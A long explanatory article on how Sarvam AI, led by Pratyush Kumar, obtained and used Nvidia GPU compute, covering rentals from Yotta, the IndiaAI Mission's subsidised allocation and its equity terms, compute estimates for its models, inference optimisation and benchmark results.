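# Pratyush Kumar on compute, GPUs and Nvidia in Indian AI

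## Sarvam's rented GPUs and Nvidia's Mumbai summit, 2023 to 2024

Pratyush Kumar is an Indian computer scientist and the co-founder and chief executive of Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru company that trains AI models for Indian languages. Training takes a lot of processing capacity, or compute. Sarvam trained its main models on graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia, and it rented the GPUs for its first large training run in 2024. The Indian government allocated Sarvam 4,096 GPUs in 2025, and Nvidia became a shareholder in 2026.

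Kumar was a researcher before he co-founded Sarvam. Outlook Business' *Changemakers 2024* lists GPU design and programming, as well as language models, among his work at Microsoft Research, IBM Research and the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, where he was on the faculty. He has a degree from IIT Bombay and a doctorate from ETH Zürich, according to a Fortune India profile on Magzter. At IIT Madras he co-founded AI4Bharat, a research group that builds open-source AI for Indian languages. Vivek Raghavan, an engineer who had worked on Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system, was a mentor there. The two men started Sarvam in mid-2023 (Fortune India gives July, Sarvam AI August) and had raised $41 million by December.

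### Clusters, and who had them

A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, the model processes a huge amount of text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. It predicts the next token, and the training software measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. This requires an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, and GPUs suit the job because they do many calculations at once.

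Each GPU can hold a copy of the model and work on a different batch of text. After every step, the GPUs combine their corrections so that all the copies stay identical. This requires a fast network between them; a thousand GPUs scattered around a country would spend most of their time waiting for data from each other. When a model is too large for one GPU's memory, engineers also have to split it across several.

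Most start-ups rent such a cluster rather than buy it. They rent from a GPU cloud, a company that keeps GPUs in its own data centres and charges by the GPU-hour (one GPU in use for one hour). Sarvam used Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU. The early supplier of H100s in India was Yotta Data Services, whose service is called Shakti Cloud.

Few GPUs were available to rent. In October 2023 IndBiz, the government's business portal, reported in *Govt considering proposal to set up 25K GPUs* that start-ups and chief executives were petitioning the state to invest in compute, which was then "very scarce and expensive". The proposal was for a cluster of 25,000 GPUs costing ₹8,000 to ₹10,000 crore (a crore is ten million). Mohanty and Ranjan (2024) pointed out in *India's Compute Conundrum* that Meta alone intended to acquire 350,000 H100s that year, fourteen times the Indian target. They attributed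 the worldwide shortage to the cost of chipmaking, a lack of skilled people and the concentration of supply in a few companies. They also asked whether India should pursue that kind of volume at all, since smaller models for specific uses would need less compute.

In March 2024 the Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, a programme to subsidise compute and model building, with a budget of ₹10,372 crore, including about ₹4,568 crore for compute, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). The money did not help anyone who wanted to train a model that spring.

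Yotta was also running late. It had planned to have 4,096 GPUs in operation by January 2024 and 16,384 by June, but the first consignment, a little over 4,000 H100s, reached its data centre on 14 March, as Yotta (2024) announced five days later. In Analytics India Magazine's *Why NVIDIA GPUs are Still Not Available in India*, which dates from about that spring, Raghavan said that high-end GPUs like the H100 were "actually not available in India", though he expected this to change soon. Nvidia ranks its resellers and cloud partners, and Yotta was in the top tier. Yotta's chief executive, Sunil Gupta, said that Nvidia was giving it "very high-priority allocations". An Indian start-up's access to H100s therefore depended partly on the priority Nvidia gave its cloud provider.

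Others worked around the shortage. Krutrim, the Ola group's AI company, was pre-training on Intel's Gaudi 2 chips, and a division of the software firm Zoho had spent a total of nearly $10 million on GPUs from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. Vishnu Vardhan, who led the Hanooman model, told the magazine that his team had to search in several places for Nvidia GPUs. He said people made the effort because so much software exists for them that someone fresh out of school can get work done.

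Outsiders cannot easily establish how many of Yotta's GPUs were available to customers. In *Yotta*, part of a later rating of GPU clouds, the analysts Nanos, Nishball and Patel noted that the company had announced more than 16,000 H100s and listed its service as one they could not yet verify.

### From a borrowed model to Sarvam-1

Sarvam avoided most of this expense with its first model, OpenHathi, which was released in December 2023 and added Hindi to Meta's open Llama-2 model. Sarvam AI's *OpenHathi Series* (2023) describes the aim as adding a language "frugally", and includes training compute among the things to save. The team added Hindi tokens to the model's vocabulary, then trained a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra parameters, so that most of the original model stayed fixed. The first phase used 1.25 billion tokens of source text in each of the two languages. Sarvam thanked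 Google Cloud for its partnership on cloud services and Nvidia for help in using GPUs efficiently, so its connection with Nvidia dates back to at least December 2023.

Sarvam-1, which followed in 2024, was trained from scratch. It has 2 billion parameters and covers ten Indian languages and English. According to Sarvam AI's *Sarvam 1*, training took five days on 1,024 GPUs in Yotta's Shakti cluster. Sarvam does not give the GPU type in that paper, but its model card for an early version names Nvidia's HGX H100 systems. Each system holds eight GPUs, so the run would have filled 128 of them, about a quarter of Yotta's first consignment.

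The compute comes to:

1,024 GPUs × 5 days × 24 hours = 122,880 GPU-hours

A model of this size fits in the memory of a single H100, but one GPU would have needed fourteen years for the run, so the other 1,023 were there for speed. The cost was probably modest. Yotta published no rate for the job, but the run took about 123,000 GPU-hours, so even at five dollars an hour it would have cost some $600,000, a small share of the $41 million that Sarvam had raised.

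That figure is a minimum for the whole project, because it excludes trial runs, failed runs and the work of making the training data. Sarvam produced much of that data with "synthetic-data-generation techniques", meaning that other models wrote or rewrote text, which also takes GPUs. In November 2024 the company updated its results after further training steps, and it is unclear whether the five days include those steps.

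For the run, Sarvam used NeMo, Nvidia's framework for preparing data and training large models. NeMo divides the work among the GPUs and handles communication between them. Sarvam also mentions "kernel fusion", which combines several small operations into one so that the GPU spends less time moving data in and out of memory. The company thanked Nvidia for help with the NeMo code and Yotta for access to the cluster.

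Accounts of how much text Sarvam-1 was trained on differ because the figure of 2 trillion tokens refers to two separate things. One is Sarvam-2T, the company's collection of Indian-language text, about a fifth of it Hindi and the rest spread almost evenly over nine other languages. For training, Sarvam added roughly the same amount of English and "a substantial collection of code". The other is the total training data for the early version described on the August 2024 model card. The card says the finished model would train on 4 trillion tokens, half English and half Indian languages. The total for Sarvam-1 is therefore about 4 trillion, though it is not clear whether that includes the code. Sarvam AI's *Sarvam Launches Revolutionary Full-Stack Generative AI Platform for India* (2024), dated 13 August, already described the model, then called Sarvam 2B, as trained on 4 trillion tokens, although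 the early version had been trained on only 2 trillion.

1,024 GPUs could process 4 trillion tokens in five days if each handled about 9,000 tokens per second. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so each GPU would perform around 110 trillion operations per second, roughly a ninth of an H100's rated peak.

Sarvam also saved compute through its tokeniser, the component that splits text into tokens. Tokenisers built mainly for English split words in Indian scripts into many small pieces. According to the model card, an average Malayalam word takes about 16 tokens in Meta's Llama 3.1 and fewer than 3 in Sarvam's model. Fewer tokens per word means less computation for the same text, both in training and in inference, when the finished model answers users. Sarvam estimated that the text in its 2 trillion Indian-language tokens would take 6 to 8 trillion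 tokens with other popular tokenisers.

### What Nvidia and Yotta said in October 2024

Sarvam-1 came out in the same week as Nvidia's AI Summit in Mumbai, held from 23 to 25 October 2024. Nvidia's Rohit Biddappa promised over 50 sessions and a conversation between Huang and Mukesh Ambani, the chairman of Reliance Industries, in *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang to Spotlight Innovation at India’s AI Summit*. Sarvam featured little in the news from the summit. The Press Trust of India's round-up of the deals, published in The Week as *Nvidia inks partnerships with TechM Infy Gnani.ai others during AI Summit 24* (2024), covers Reliance, Tata, Infosys, Zoho and several others, but not Sarvam. It reports that Nvidia would supply more H100-generation chips to Yotta, and that Huang expected India's compute capacity to grow twentyfold in 2024.

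Nvidia's account of Sarvam takes up three short paragraphs in a company blog post by Vishal Dhupar, *India Enterprises Serve Over a Billion Local Language Speakers*. The post also covers eight other Indian companies, including Flipkart, Krutrim and Tata Consultancy Services. Dhupar called Sarvam 1 "India's first homegrown, multilingual LLM" (large language model) and wrote that Sarvam had trained it from scratch on domestic infrastructure with H100 GPUs. The rest of the passage on Sarvam lists Nvidia software.

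Two of the products are for training. NeMo Curator cleans and filters the text, removes duplicates and can help generate synthetic data, and the NeMo Framework runs the training. The others serve the finished models, which in Sarvam's case are used mainly for voice agents that talk to a company's customers by telephone. When a caller speaks, software has to turn the speech into text, pass the text to a language model and turn the reply back into speech, quickly enough that the pause does not feel odd. Riva is Nvidia's toolkit for the speech steps. TensorRT-LLM converts a trained language model into a form that runs faster on Nvidia GPUs. Triton Inference Server receives requests from many callers at once, groups them and sends them to the right model. NIM packages a model with its serving software so that a customer can install both as one unit. Dhupar wrote that Sarvam used these tools to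 get response times below a second.

He did not explain how much of Sarvam's service relied on each of them, and Sarvam sells its own speech models, so its use of Riva may have been partial. Sarvam still depended on Nvidia, because TensorRT-LLM works only on Nvidia's GPUs, and a company that builds its service around it has to redo that work to switch to another maker's chips. Nvidia was also becoming something of a competitor. The main announcement in Dhupar's post was Nvidia's own 4-billion-parameter Hindi model, about twice the size of Sarvam-1.

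Dhupar introduced Sarvam as a member of Nvidia Inception, a free support programme for start-ups. In *Start Local, Go Global*, Nvidia's Unnikrishnan put its Indian membership at more than 2,000 start-ups and described the benefits as technical training, tools, help with reaching customers and introductions to venture capitalists. The benefits listed there did not include Nvidia buying shares in members or giving them GPUs. Membership does show that Sarvam could reach Nvidia's engineers and sales staff, as could the other members.

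Yotta published its own announcement on 24 October. Yotta (2024) presented the relationship as a partnership, though in substance Yotta was the supplier and Sarvam the customer. Sarvam would get "flexible access" to Nvidia hardware and software at what Yotta called highly competitive prices, and could pay by the hour or reserve capacity for longer. Yotta would also sell Sarvam's products on its marketplace. Raghavan spoke for Sarvam as its founder in the announcement, saying that Yotta's computing power would let the company deliver "reliable and affordable AI solutions". Kumar does not appear in it. Yotta's claim of seamless performance is open to some doubt, since NVIDIA's later case study, *Sarvam Brings Sovereign AI to 1.4 Billion People*, mentions that Sarvam's early GPU clusters were unreliable during month-long runs, though it does not name whose clusters they were.

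### Kumar's own words

Kumar said little in public about compute in these two years. In Sarvam AI's funding announcement of December 2023, *Announcing Series A*, he talked about attracting researchers to India and making AI accessible to all. In an interview with Analytics India Magazine the same month, he said the team started with Llama because it was probably "the most dominant model in people's minds" and they wanted to show that Indian languages could be added to it. Raghavan, rather than Kumar, brought up the cost of "substantial computational efforts" in that interview. In The Hindu's *You can’t be using OpenAI’s GPT-4 to scale this tech* (2024), Raghavan also named compute and hiring as the two main uses for the new money.

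In mid-2024, Mint's *Amid push for Indian AI, myriad challenges pose concerns* named access to processors and collecting Indian-language data as the biggest challenges for Indian AI companies, and cited Kumar as a founder who had raised such difficulties. At the Global India AI Summit that year, Kumar praised open source and the government's work on language technology. Paromita Gupta's *India's Road Map Towards Building Foundation LLMs in India*, also from mid-2024, mentions the need for "extensive computing power" after his name, but the line reads as the reporter's own background and cannot safely be attributed to him.

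Kumar made his one clear statement when Sarvam launched Sarvam-1 in October. TelecomTalk's *Sarvam AI Launches Sarvam-1, New Language Model Optimised for Indian Languages* quotes him calling it the first model trained from scratch with "data, research, and compute being fully in India". He called this the beginning of a mission to build "full stack sovereign AI" and added, "We are deeply excited to be working together with Nvidia towards this mission."

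Sovereign AI usually means AI whose models, data and infrastructure are controlled by the country using it, though people disagree about how much control is enough. Kumar's claim about compute is true if he meant location, since the GPUs were in an Indian company's data centre. The chips and the training software were Nvidia's, and Kumar evidently saw no conflict between that and the word "sovereign".

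## The government's GPUs and what Sarvam gave for them, 2025

In April 2025 the Indian government agreed to provide Sarvam with 4,096 H100s for six months to train a new model from scratch. The model was to be much larger than Sarvam-1, which had needed a quarter as many GPUs for five days. The GPUs again came from Yotta, but this time the state paid at least part of the rent. The state's share is unclear because officials, reporters and Sarvam's founders have described the terms differently.

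### How the IndiaAI Mission sets a price

The IndiaAI Mission mostly subsidises GPU rental rather than buying GPUs. It approves private cloud companies, sends approved users to them and covers part of the rent, as the personal site veda.ng explains. Prices were set by a tender that the government opened in August 2024. Nineteen companies responded, ten passed the technical review, and officials opened their price bids on 22 January 2025. The lowest bid for each type of GPU became the price for everyone, and other bidders could supply that type only if they agreed to match it. The Mission would pay up to 40% of the cost for eligible users.

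The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025) lists the winning bids. E2E Networks bid lowest for the H100 SXM, the version built for eight-GPU servers, at ₹170 per GPU-hour on demand or ₹139 with a six-month reservation. Yotta was also among the ten selected companies, so it could rent out H100s under the scheme only at E2E's price.

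The ministry compared the ₹139 with a "market price" of ₹400.50 and calculated a discount of 65%. That comparison is weak because, in the same table, the market price of a set of eight H100s is more than ₹1,280 per GPU, three times the price of one rented alone. A better comparison is the international rate of $2.3 to $3 an hour that the ministry itself cited, according to Inc42's *Govt To Offer 100% Compute Subsidy To Sarvam, Others For Foundational Models*. At about ₹85 to the dollar, ₹139 is $1.64, which is 29% to 45% below that rate before any subsidy.

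A second tender in May 2025 lowered the on-demand price of an H100 to ₹153 an hour. It also raised the number of GPUs on offer to 34,333, though the additional ones were not yet running (Press Information Bureau, *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs*, 2025). By December the total had passed 38,000. Jain and Thakur, of the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser, give the subsidised rate as ₹65 an hour in a 2026 white paper, but veda.ng points out that this rate applies to entry-level GPUs. An H100 reserved for six months at E2E's price would still cost ₹83 an hour after a 40% subsidy.

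### The first of 67

On 30 January 2025, the day it published the prices, the ministry invited proposals for Indian foundation models, large general-purpose models on which many applications can be built. Reviewers were to assess each team's record, technical approach, data, timetable and budget. Applicants could submit proposals at any time, and the Mission reviewed them in monthly batches.

Kumar told NDTV that spring that India needed to think about sovereign models because "we have the risk of being left out if we don't step up", as had happened with earlier generations of technology. Inc42's *Sarvam, Gnani Likely To Get Incentives For Building AI Models* quotes the interview.

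The government selected Sarvam on 26 April. It was the first company chosen from 67 applicants, according to Indian Startup News' *Sarvam AI to receive access to more than 4,000 Nvidia GPUs*. The 67 were probably an early batch, since the Mission had received 506 proposals by the end of that month. Two days after the selection, Financial Express' editorial *Big leap for IndiaAI* (2025) welcomed the speed of the decision but warned that the road ahead was "fraught with challenges".

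Entrepreneur India's *Sarvam AI to Build India's First Homegrown GenAI Platform in Six Months* reported that Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister responsible, at first said the model would have 70 billion parameters. By 30 May the government was describing an open-source model of 120 billion parameters, sixty times the size of Sarvam-1. It also announced three more companies that day: Soket AI, Gnani.ai and Gan.ai.

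These companies could count on compute but not on money. Soket's founder, Abhishek Upperwal, told Inc42 that he had also asked for ₹14.5 crore in cash because collecting and cleaning training data is expensive. He expected to get the GPUs but called the cash "uncertain".

### The bill and the delivery

The published cost of Sarvam's allocation was ₹246.71 crore, and the subsidy was ₹98.68 crore. Both figures come from the IndiaAI website, according to TICE News' *IndiaAI Mission Powers Sarvam's Open Source Leap in AI*. The subsidy is 40% of the cost, the Mission's standard maximum. Taking six months as 180 days:

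4,096 GPUs × 180 days × 24 hours = 17,694,720 GPU-hours

₹246.71 crore ÷ 17.7 million GPU-hours = about ₹139 per GPU-hour

This is E2E's six-month price from the January tender. The reported "project cost" is therefore almost certainly the rent for the GPUs, with little or nothing for salaries, data or later use of the model. A 40% subsidy brings the hourly price down to about ₹84.

The allocation provided 144 times the GPU-hours used to train Sarvam-1. It cost about $29 million at the tender price. At the international rates the ministry cited, it would have cost $41 million to $53 million, at least as much as Sarvam had raised by the end of 2023.

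By mid-2025 the Mission had paid out about ₹111.85 crore in GPU subsidies to all users, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups Building Foundational AI*. If that total includes Sarvam's ₹98.68 crore, Sarvam received 88% of it.

In about June 2025, well over a month after its selection, Sarvam had little more than a third of its GPU cluster. A progress review from that time, summarised in Inc42's *Over 17K GPUs Installed Under IndiaAI Mission*, found that Yotta had 1,504 H100s running for Sarvam and another 108 in reserve. Engineers from Yotta and Nvidia were still testing the cluster's other 2,592 at Yotta's data centre in Navi Mumbai, and Yotta was due to hand them over by 10 July.

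How much GPU time Sarvam lost as a result depends on when the six months began, which neither side appears to have made public. If the period had started for every GPU on the day of the selection, Sarvam would have lost about 4.7 million GPU-hours, or 26% of the total, from the late batch alone. If it started when the last GPUs arrived, it ran until January 2026, which fits better with Sarvam presenting the resulting models in February 2026. The full cluster did come into use at some point. In its promotional case study, NVIDIA describes "near-linear scaling" of Sarvam's training across more than 4,096 H100s at Yotta, meaning that adding GPUs sped up the work almost in proportion.

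### "Public funds" and Kumar's reply

Criticism began within days of the selection. The publicly known amount of support was then ₹220 crore, and The Morning Context's *Should Sarvam AI open-source its models after getting government support?* asked whether taxpayers should get an open model in return. The magazine quoted a critic who compared Sarvam with DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had released a strong open model using private money. Paras Chopra, the founder of the software company Wingify, made a similar argument.

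Kumar answered that the Mission's funding was a compute-for-equity arrangement rather than a gift, with the state providing GPUs and receiving a share of the company, according to Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open-Source IndiaAI Mission's Foundational LLMs*. He also pointed to Sarvam's promise to build public-interest applications and lower the cost of inference in India.

That reply deals with only part of the complaint, because shares give the government a claim on Sarvam's future value but do not let a researcher or a rival start-up use the model. Sarvam conceded the point in mid-2025, when Raghavan told The Economic Times that the company would release the models under permissive open-source licences. Outlook Business attributed the decision to public pressure, but that may not have been the only reason, since the government had already called the planned model open source in its 30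 May announcement.

Outlook Business cited unnamed experts who wanted the Mission to use more of its GPUs for inference and practical applications instead of training large models. They also argued that cloud companies need to keep their GPUs in constant use to recover the cost within about three years, before the hardware loses its value.

### What the state received

Kumar's account of the deal differs slightly from the official call for proposals. The call offered selected companies a grant, compute credits or both, paid out as they reached milestones. Outlook Business' *Govt May Take Equity Stake In AI model Makers* quotes the call as saying that IndiaAI "may infuse further funding" after that in exchange for equity, on terms to be agreed. In Kumar's account, Sarvam was giving equity for the GPUs themselves.

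The share of the bill the state covered is also disputed. In mid-2025 an unnamed person "directly familiar" with the scheme told Moneycontrol that foundation models were getting a 100% subsidy on compute, and that the 40% rate was for inference and other work. Outlook Business repeated this claim in an article that also gave Sarvam's subsidy as ₹98.68 crore, which is 40% of the bill, and did not explain the difference.

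Two government documents from February 2026 add to the confusion. Press Information Bureau's *India AI Stack* (2026) puts state support at "up to 25%" of start-ups' compute costs, through a mix of grants and equity. For Sarvam that would be about ₹62 crore, which matches no other figure on record. Press Information Bureau's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026), published less than three weeks later, lists ₹246.72 crore in "financial and compute support" for Sarvam, which is the whole compute bill, allowing for rounding.

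Raghavan gave the clearest account from inside the company in *There's no reason we can't do these things in India*, Business Today's early 2026 interview with both founders. He said the support "may not technically be a grant". Sarvam rented the GPUs below the market rate, and an equity-based arrangement meant it did not have to pay "the full amount in cash". He put the funding at $25 million to $30 million, a range that includes the full ₹246.71 crore.

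Later in 2026, Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake in AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission* reported, citing The Economic Times, that the equity took the form of compulsorily convertible debentures issued to the government. These are loans that must convert into shares, so the lender becomes a shareholder instead of being repaid in cash. Start-ups often use such instruments to put off agreeing on a valuation until a later funding round. Sarvam's debentures were expected to convert during a round that valued the company at about $1.5 billion, giving the government a stake of 1% to 2%. An official told The Economic Times that the Mission's support had to lead to some "value capture" for the state.

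Most of these accounts are consistent if the Mission paid 40% of the rent as a subsidy and took debentures for the other 60%, about ₹148 crore. Sarvam would then have paid no cash for the GPUs, which would explain the talk of a 100% subsidy, and the total support would equal the full rent. The size of the stake also fits this arrangement. At ₹90 to the dollar and a valuation of $1.5 billion, ₹148 crore would buy 1.1% of Sarvam, and the full ₹246.72 crore would buy 1.8%.

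This is an inference, and the agreement does not appear to be public. The Free Press Journal linked the debentures to the subsidised access, which could mean that they cover only the ₹98.68 crore. At the round's price, that amount would buy 0.7%, less than the reported range, but debentures of this kind often convert at a discount, which would raise the figure. Sarvam may also have paid part of the amount in cash, since Raghavan spoke of not paying "the full amount in cash". It is also unclear whether the debentures have converted.

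### Did Sarvam need the government?

In June 2025, Kumar played down the state's role. Sarvam had just released Sarvam-M, a model with 24 billion parameters, and some critics objected that it was built on a model from the French company Mistral. The government had selected Sarvam a month earlier to build a different model, and the two were easy to confuse. Das (2025), in *Sarvam AI Charts Full-Stack Future With Model, Apps*, reported that Kumar and his investors thought the criticism unfair. Kumar said that Sarvam was "not just a model builder" and would also work on applications. He called the government funding "just incidental" and said "it will not define the way forward for Sarvam".

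Raghavan took nearly the opposite view in the Business Today interview. He did not think Sarvam could have built its new model without the IndiaAI Mission, and he called the support "critical".

The two statements do not strictly contradict each other. Kumar was talking about the company's direction, when critics were treating it as a state project, and Raghavan was talking about one model after Sarvam had finished it. On the GPUs alone, though, the figures support Raghavan. Even at the tender price, the rent came to about 70% of the $41 million that Sarvam had raised by the end of 2023. Researchers' pay and data preparation would have been additional expenses.

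## Kumar's case that useful models need less compute, early 2026

In February 2026, at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, Sarvam presented the models it had trained on the government's GPUs. The two main ones, Sarvam-30B and Sarvam-105B, have roughly 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. Over the following weeks Kumar used them to argue that useful AI models need far less money and compute than most people had assumed.

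In a joint interview with Raghavan for Business Today, Kumar said Sarvam had trained "significantly useful models" with far fewer resources (Padmanabhan, *Sarvam AI can train competitive models*, 2026). He said this was possible because Sarvam's team had done the hard work itself and because the technology had improved so much in two years that models had become cheaper to build. "We are in a deflationary world of AI," he said. People had expected moats, or lasting advantages that keep competitors out, to leave a couple of companies building language models for the whole world, but he concluded that "they are not there".

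That article's headline included a promise of competitive models "for a fraction of Big Tech's cost", but Kumar gave no numbers in his quoted remarks. Raghavan gave the figure of $25 million to $30 million.

The interviewer also brought up Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had suggested that India perhaps should not attempt such models, and the stereotype that Indians are better at jugaad, an improvised workaround. Kumar answered that people confuse two kinds of frugality. He called jugaad a hack, "not doing the right thing", and said Sarvam was doing the proper work with fewer resources. In Business Today's *The Sarvam Moment*, he said the company judged itself by how much of the knowledge needed to build a competitive model it could develop in-house. The core group building the language models had about 15 people.

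Kumar acknowledged that the work was expensive, telling Padmanabhan, "This is an area which is capital intensive." At a summit held by the broadcaster NDTV, he said of Nvidia's GPUs, "We need to burn a lot of their chips to train these models," according to NDTV's *You Need To Have Ability To Suffer*. This is compatible with his case that useful models need less compute, since the price of a model can fall every year and still be more than most companies can pay.

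### How much compute the two models took

Both models are mixtures of experts. Most of their layers contain 128 small sub-networks called experts, and for each token the model uses only a few of them (six in Sarvam-30B, eight in Sarvam-105B), plus one shared expert that handles every token. The amount of arithmetic depends on the parameters that are active for each token. Sarvam-105B uses about 10 billion of its 106 billion parameters per token, and Sarvam-30B uses about 2.4 billion of its 32 billion, according to Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026).

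Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* puts the training text at 16 trillion tokens for the smaller model and 12 trillion for the larger. It gives no GPU-hours and no cost, and Sarvam does not appear to have disclosed either elsewhere. The rule of thumb used earlier for Sarvam-1, six operations per parameter per token, gives a rough figure. Epoch AI's *Estimation* recommends counting only the active experts for models of this type:

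Sarvam-30B: 6 × 2.4 billion × 16 trillion = 2.3 × 10²³ operations

Sarvam-105B: 6 × 10 billion × 12 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

The total is about 9.5 × 10²³ operations, twenty times the figure for Sarvam-1. An H100 has a rated peak of about 989 trillion operations per second at the precision most teams use for training. According to Epoch AI, large training runs typically reach 30% to 50% of peak. At 30%:

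4,096 GPUs × 989 trillion × 0.3 = 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second

9.5 × 10²³ ÷ 1.2 × 10¹⁸ = about 780,000 seconds, or nine days

This is an estimate from published figures, not a number from Sarvam, and it assumes the GPUs ran at 30% of peak. If they ran at 11%, as they seem to have done for Sarvam-1, the two runs would have taken 25 days. The runs would also have taken about 25 days at 30% on the 1,504 GPUs that Sarvam had in June 2025.

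Nine days on the full cluster is about 890,000 GPU-hours, or 5% of the government allocation. At the tender price it would have cost some ₹12 crore, about $1.5 million. That looks like strong support for Kumar, but it covers only the final pre-training of two models. It leaves out:

- trial runs, including the "multiple ablations" (tests that change one ingredient at a time) with which Sarvam chose its mix of training text
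- synthetic data, which Sarvam generated for every category of text
- a third model, with 3 billion parameters
- reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems several times over and the software rewards the better answers
- crashes, restarts and idle time.

These can easily add up to more than the final run. By January 2026, two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, had disclosed their spending on compute for research and development as part of their stock market listings. Epoch AI compared those sums with the cost of the models they had released and added its earlier estimate for OpenAI. At all three companies, final training runs made up less than half of the spending. Sarvam's rent of ₹246.71 crore is therefore a fairer measure of the models' compute cost than ₹12 crore, although no public record shows how much of the other 95% went on experiments and how much on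 unrelated models or idle time.

Much of the saving came from the mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of a model's parameters for each token. If both models had used all their parameters for every token, training on the same text would have required about eleven times as many operations, or roughly 100 days on the full cluster. (Such models would probably have been somewhat better, so the comparison overstates the design's advantage.) Sarvam did not invent this design. The larger model also compresses its working memory with a technique similar to one in DeepSeek-V3, and its reinforcement learning builds on methods that Chinese labs had published. This supports Kumar's view that the technology has become cheaper for everyone. It also means that Sarvam's low cost depended partly on research that richer companies had paid for and published.

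### Nvidia's libraries and engineers

Sarvam says it developed and ran every stage of training in-house, though it also thanks Nvidia for libraries used in pre-training, alignment and serving. Nvidia describes a larger role in its engineering post about the project, writing that its engineers "helped Sarvam AI build 3B, 30B, and 100B foundational models". Both accounts could be accurate if Sarvam chose the data and the design while Nvidia supplied tools and advice. But none of the published costs include the time of Nvidia's engineers.

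The libraries included NeMo, which Sarvam had already used in 2024; NeMo-RL, its companion for reinforcement learning; and Megatron-LM, which spreads a model over many GPUs. Sarvam-1 fitted on one H100, but Sarvam-105B is too large. At two bytes per parameter, it takes up about 210 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Training needs several times more memory because it also stores corrections for each parameter.

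Engineers can divide such a model by placing different layers on different GPUs, sharing one large multiplication among several, distributing the experts, or cutting a long text into sections. They then copy the whole arrangement many times, as they would a smaller model. A badly chosen division slows down the entire cluster. Nvidia's case study calls Megatron-LM's combination of methods "6D parallelism" and attributes the near-linear scaling across Sarvam's cluster to it and to Nvidia's InfiniBand network. It does not give the share of peak speed the GPUs reached, which would settle how long the runs took.

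Large runs are also fragile because the GPUs work in step. A single faulty one can halt the others, and the team then has to go back to the last saved copy of the model. The unreliable early clusters mentioned in the case study were therefore a serious problem in month-long runs. The GPUs also often sat underused while ordinary processors prepared the text. In this customer story, Nvidia presents its own products as the solution and gives no figure for the hours Sarvam had lost.

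### Getting twice as much from each H100

Training a model is a one-off cost, but inference costs money every time someone uses the model. Kumar wanted to get from "I trained a model" to use "at a population scale", so the number of users each GPU could serve mattered to his argument at least as much as the cost of training.

Engineers from Sarvam and Nvidia worked on this together, using Sarvam-30B and a simulated workload for telephone voice agents. A typical request had 3,584 tokens of input and 128 of output. For 95% of requests, the first token had to arrive within a second and each later one within 15 milliseconds. Nvidia's charts compare the set-ups with each user receiving 75 tokens per second. At the start, with the model spread over two H100s, each GPU produced 998 tokens per second, enough for about 13 users at a time.

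The engineers began with the kernels, the small programs that a GPU runs for each operation. The heavy arithmetic already ran well, but lighter tasks, such as choosing the experts and marking each token's position, caused delays by repeatedly fetching the same data from memory. The engineers merged these steps, which cut the time per layer from 560 to 134 microseconds for choosing experts and from 414 to 54 microseconds for marking positions. Throughput rose to 1,255 tokens per second.

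Next they changed how the serving software scheduled its work. A model first processes the whole prompt, which is limited by how fast the GPU can calculate, and then generates its reply token by token, which is limited by how fast the GPU can fetch data from memory. The software had been alternating between these two stages. When it mixed them in the same batch, each stage used a part of the GPU that the other left idle, and throughput reached about 1.3 times the starting level.

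The biggest gain came from processing prompts on one GPU and generating replies on another. At 8-bit precision, Sarvam-30B fits on one H100, so the engineers put a full copy on each GPU, and the GPUs no longer had to send tokens to experts on the other card. This setup replaced the mixed batches but kept the faster kernels. It produced 1,995 tokens per second per GPU, twice the original figure.

Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs roughly doubled that again, with a single B200 serving the model at about four times the original rate per GPU. At a faster target of 100 tokens per second for each user, the B200 produced 3,571 tokens per second, against 1,274 for the improved H100 set-up. Part of this gain came from storing the model's parameters at 4-bit precision, which the H100 test did not use. A B200 also costs more to rent than an H100, which would offset part of the saving per token from higher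 throughput.

These benchmark results come from the company that sells the GPUs, but they are detailed, and the method is specific enough for other engineers to check. They support Kumar's point about efficiency fairly well because the first doubling required no new hardware. Sarvam AI also reports gains on cheaper equipment, including 20% to 40% faster text generation on a MacBook Pro, which has no Nvidia chip.

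Kumar's comment on Nvidia's help comes from an Nvidia case study and is customer publicity. He says Nvidia's platform "turned our research infrastructure into a unified, production-grade AI factory", names five Nvidia products and ends with "That's what it takes to build sovereign AI at a national scale." He also describes Sarvam as delivering voice AI to "over a billion people", which can only mean people who could in principle use it. According to Business Standard's *India will lead in AI adoption, scale over next decade* (2026), Kumar said in September 2026 that Sarvam had handled 350 million minutes of voice AI in twelve months, which works out to about 15 seconds per Indian.

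### How useful the models are

Kumar's argument requires models that are good and need less compute. On 2 April 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, published scores of 18 for Sarvam-105B and 12 for Sarvam-30B on its Intelligence Index, an average of general tests such as coding, reasoning and factual knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had led with 51 when version 4.0 of the index came out, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*.

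A comparison with free models of similar size is fairer, and Sarvam trailed those too:

| Model | Score | Similar-sized open models |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-105B | 18 | INTELLECT-3 (22), GLM-4.5-Air (23), Mistral Small 4 (27), gpt-oss-120B (33) |
| Sarvam-30B | 12 | Qwen3 32B (17), Qwen3 30B (22), Nemotron Cascade 2 (28), GLM-4.7-Flash (30) |

Artificial Analysis suggests that Sarvam's rivals had an advantage because they activate more parameters per token, but OpenAI says gpt-oss-120B activates about 5 billion, half as many as Sarvam-105B. Both Sarvam models tended to answer questions they should have declined, and so gave many false answers. On a hard test of tasks in a computer terminal, Sarvam-105B completed 1.5% and GLM-4.5-Air 20.5%.

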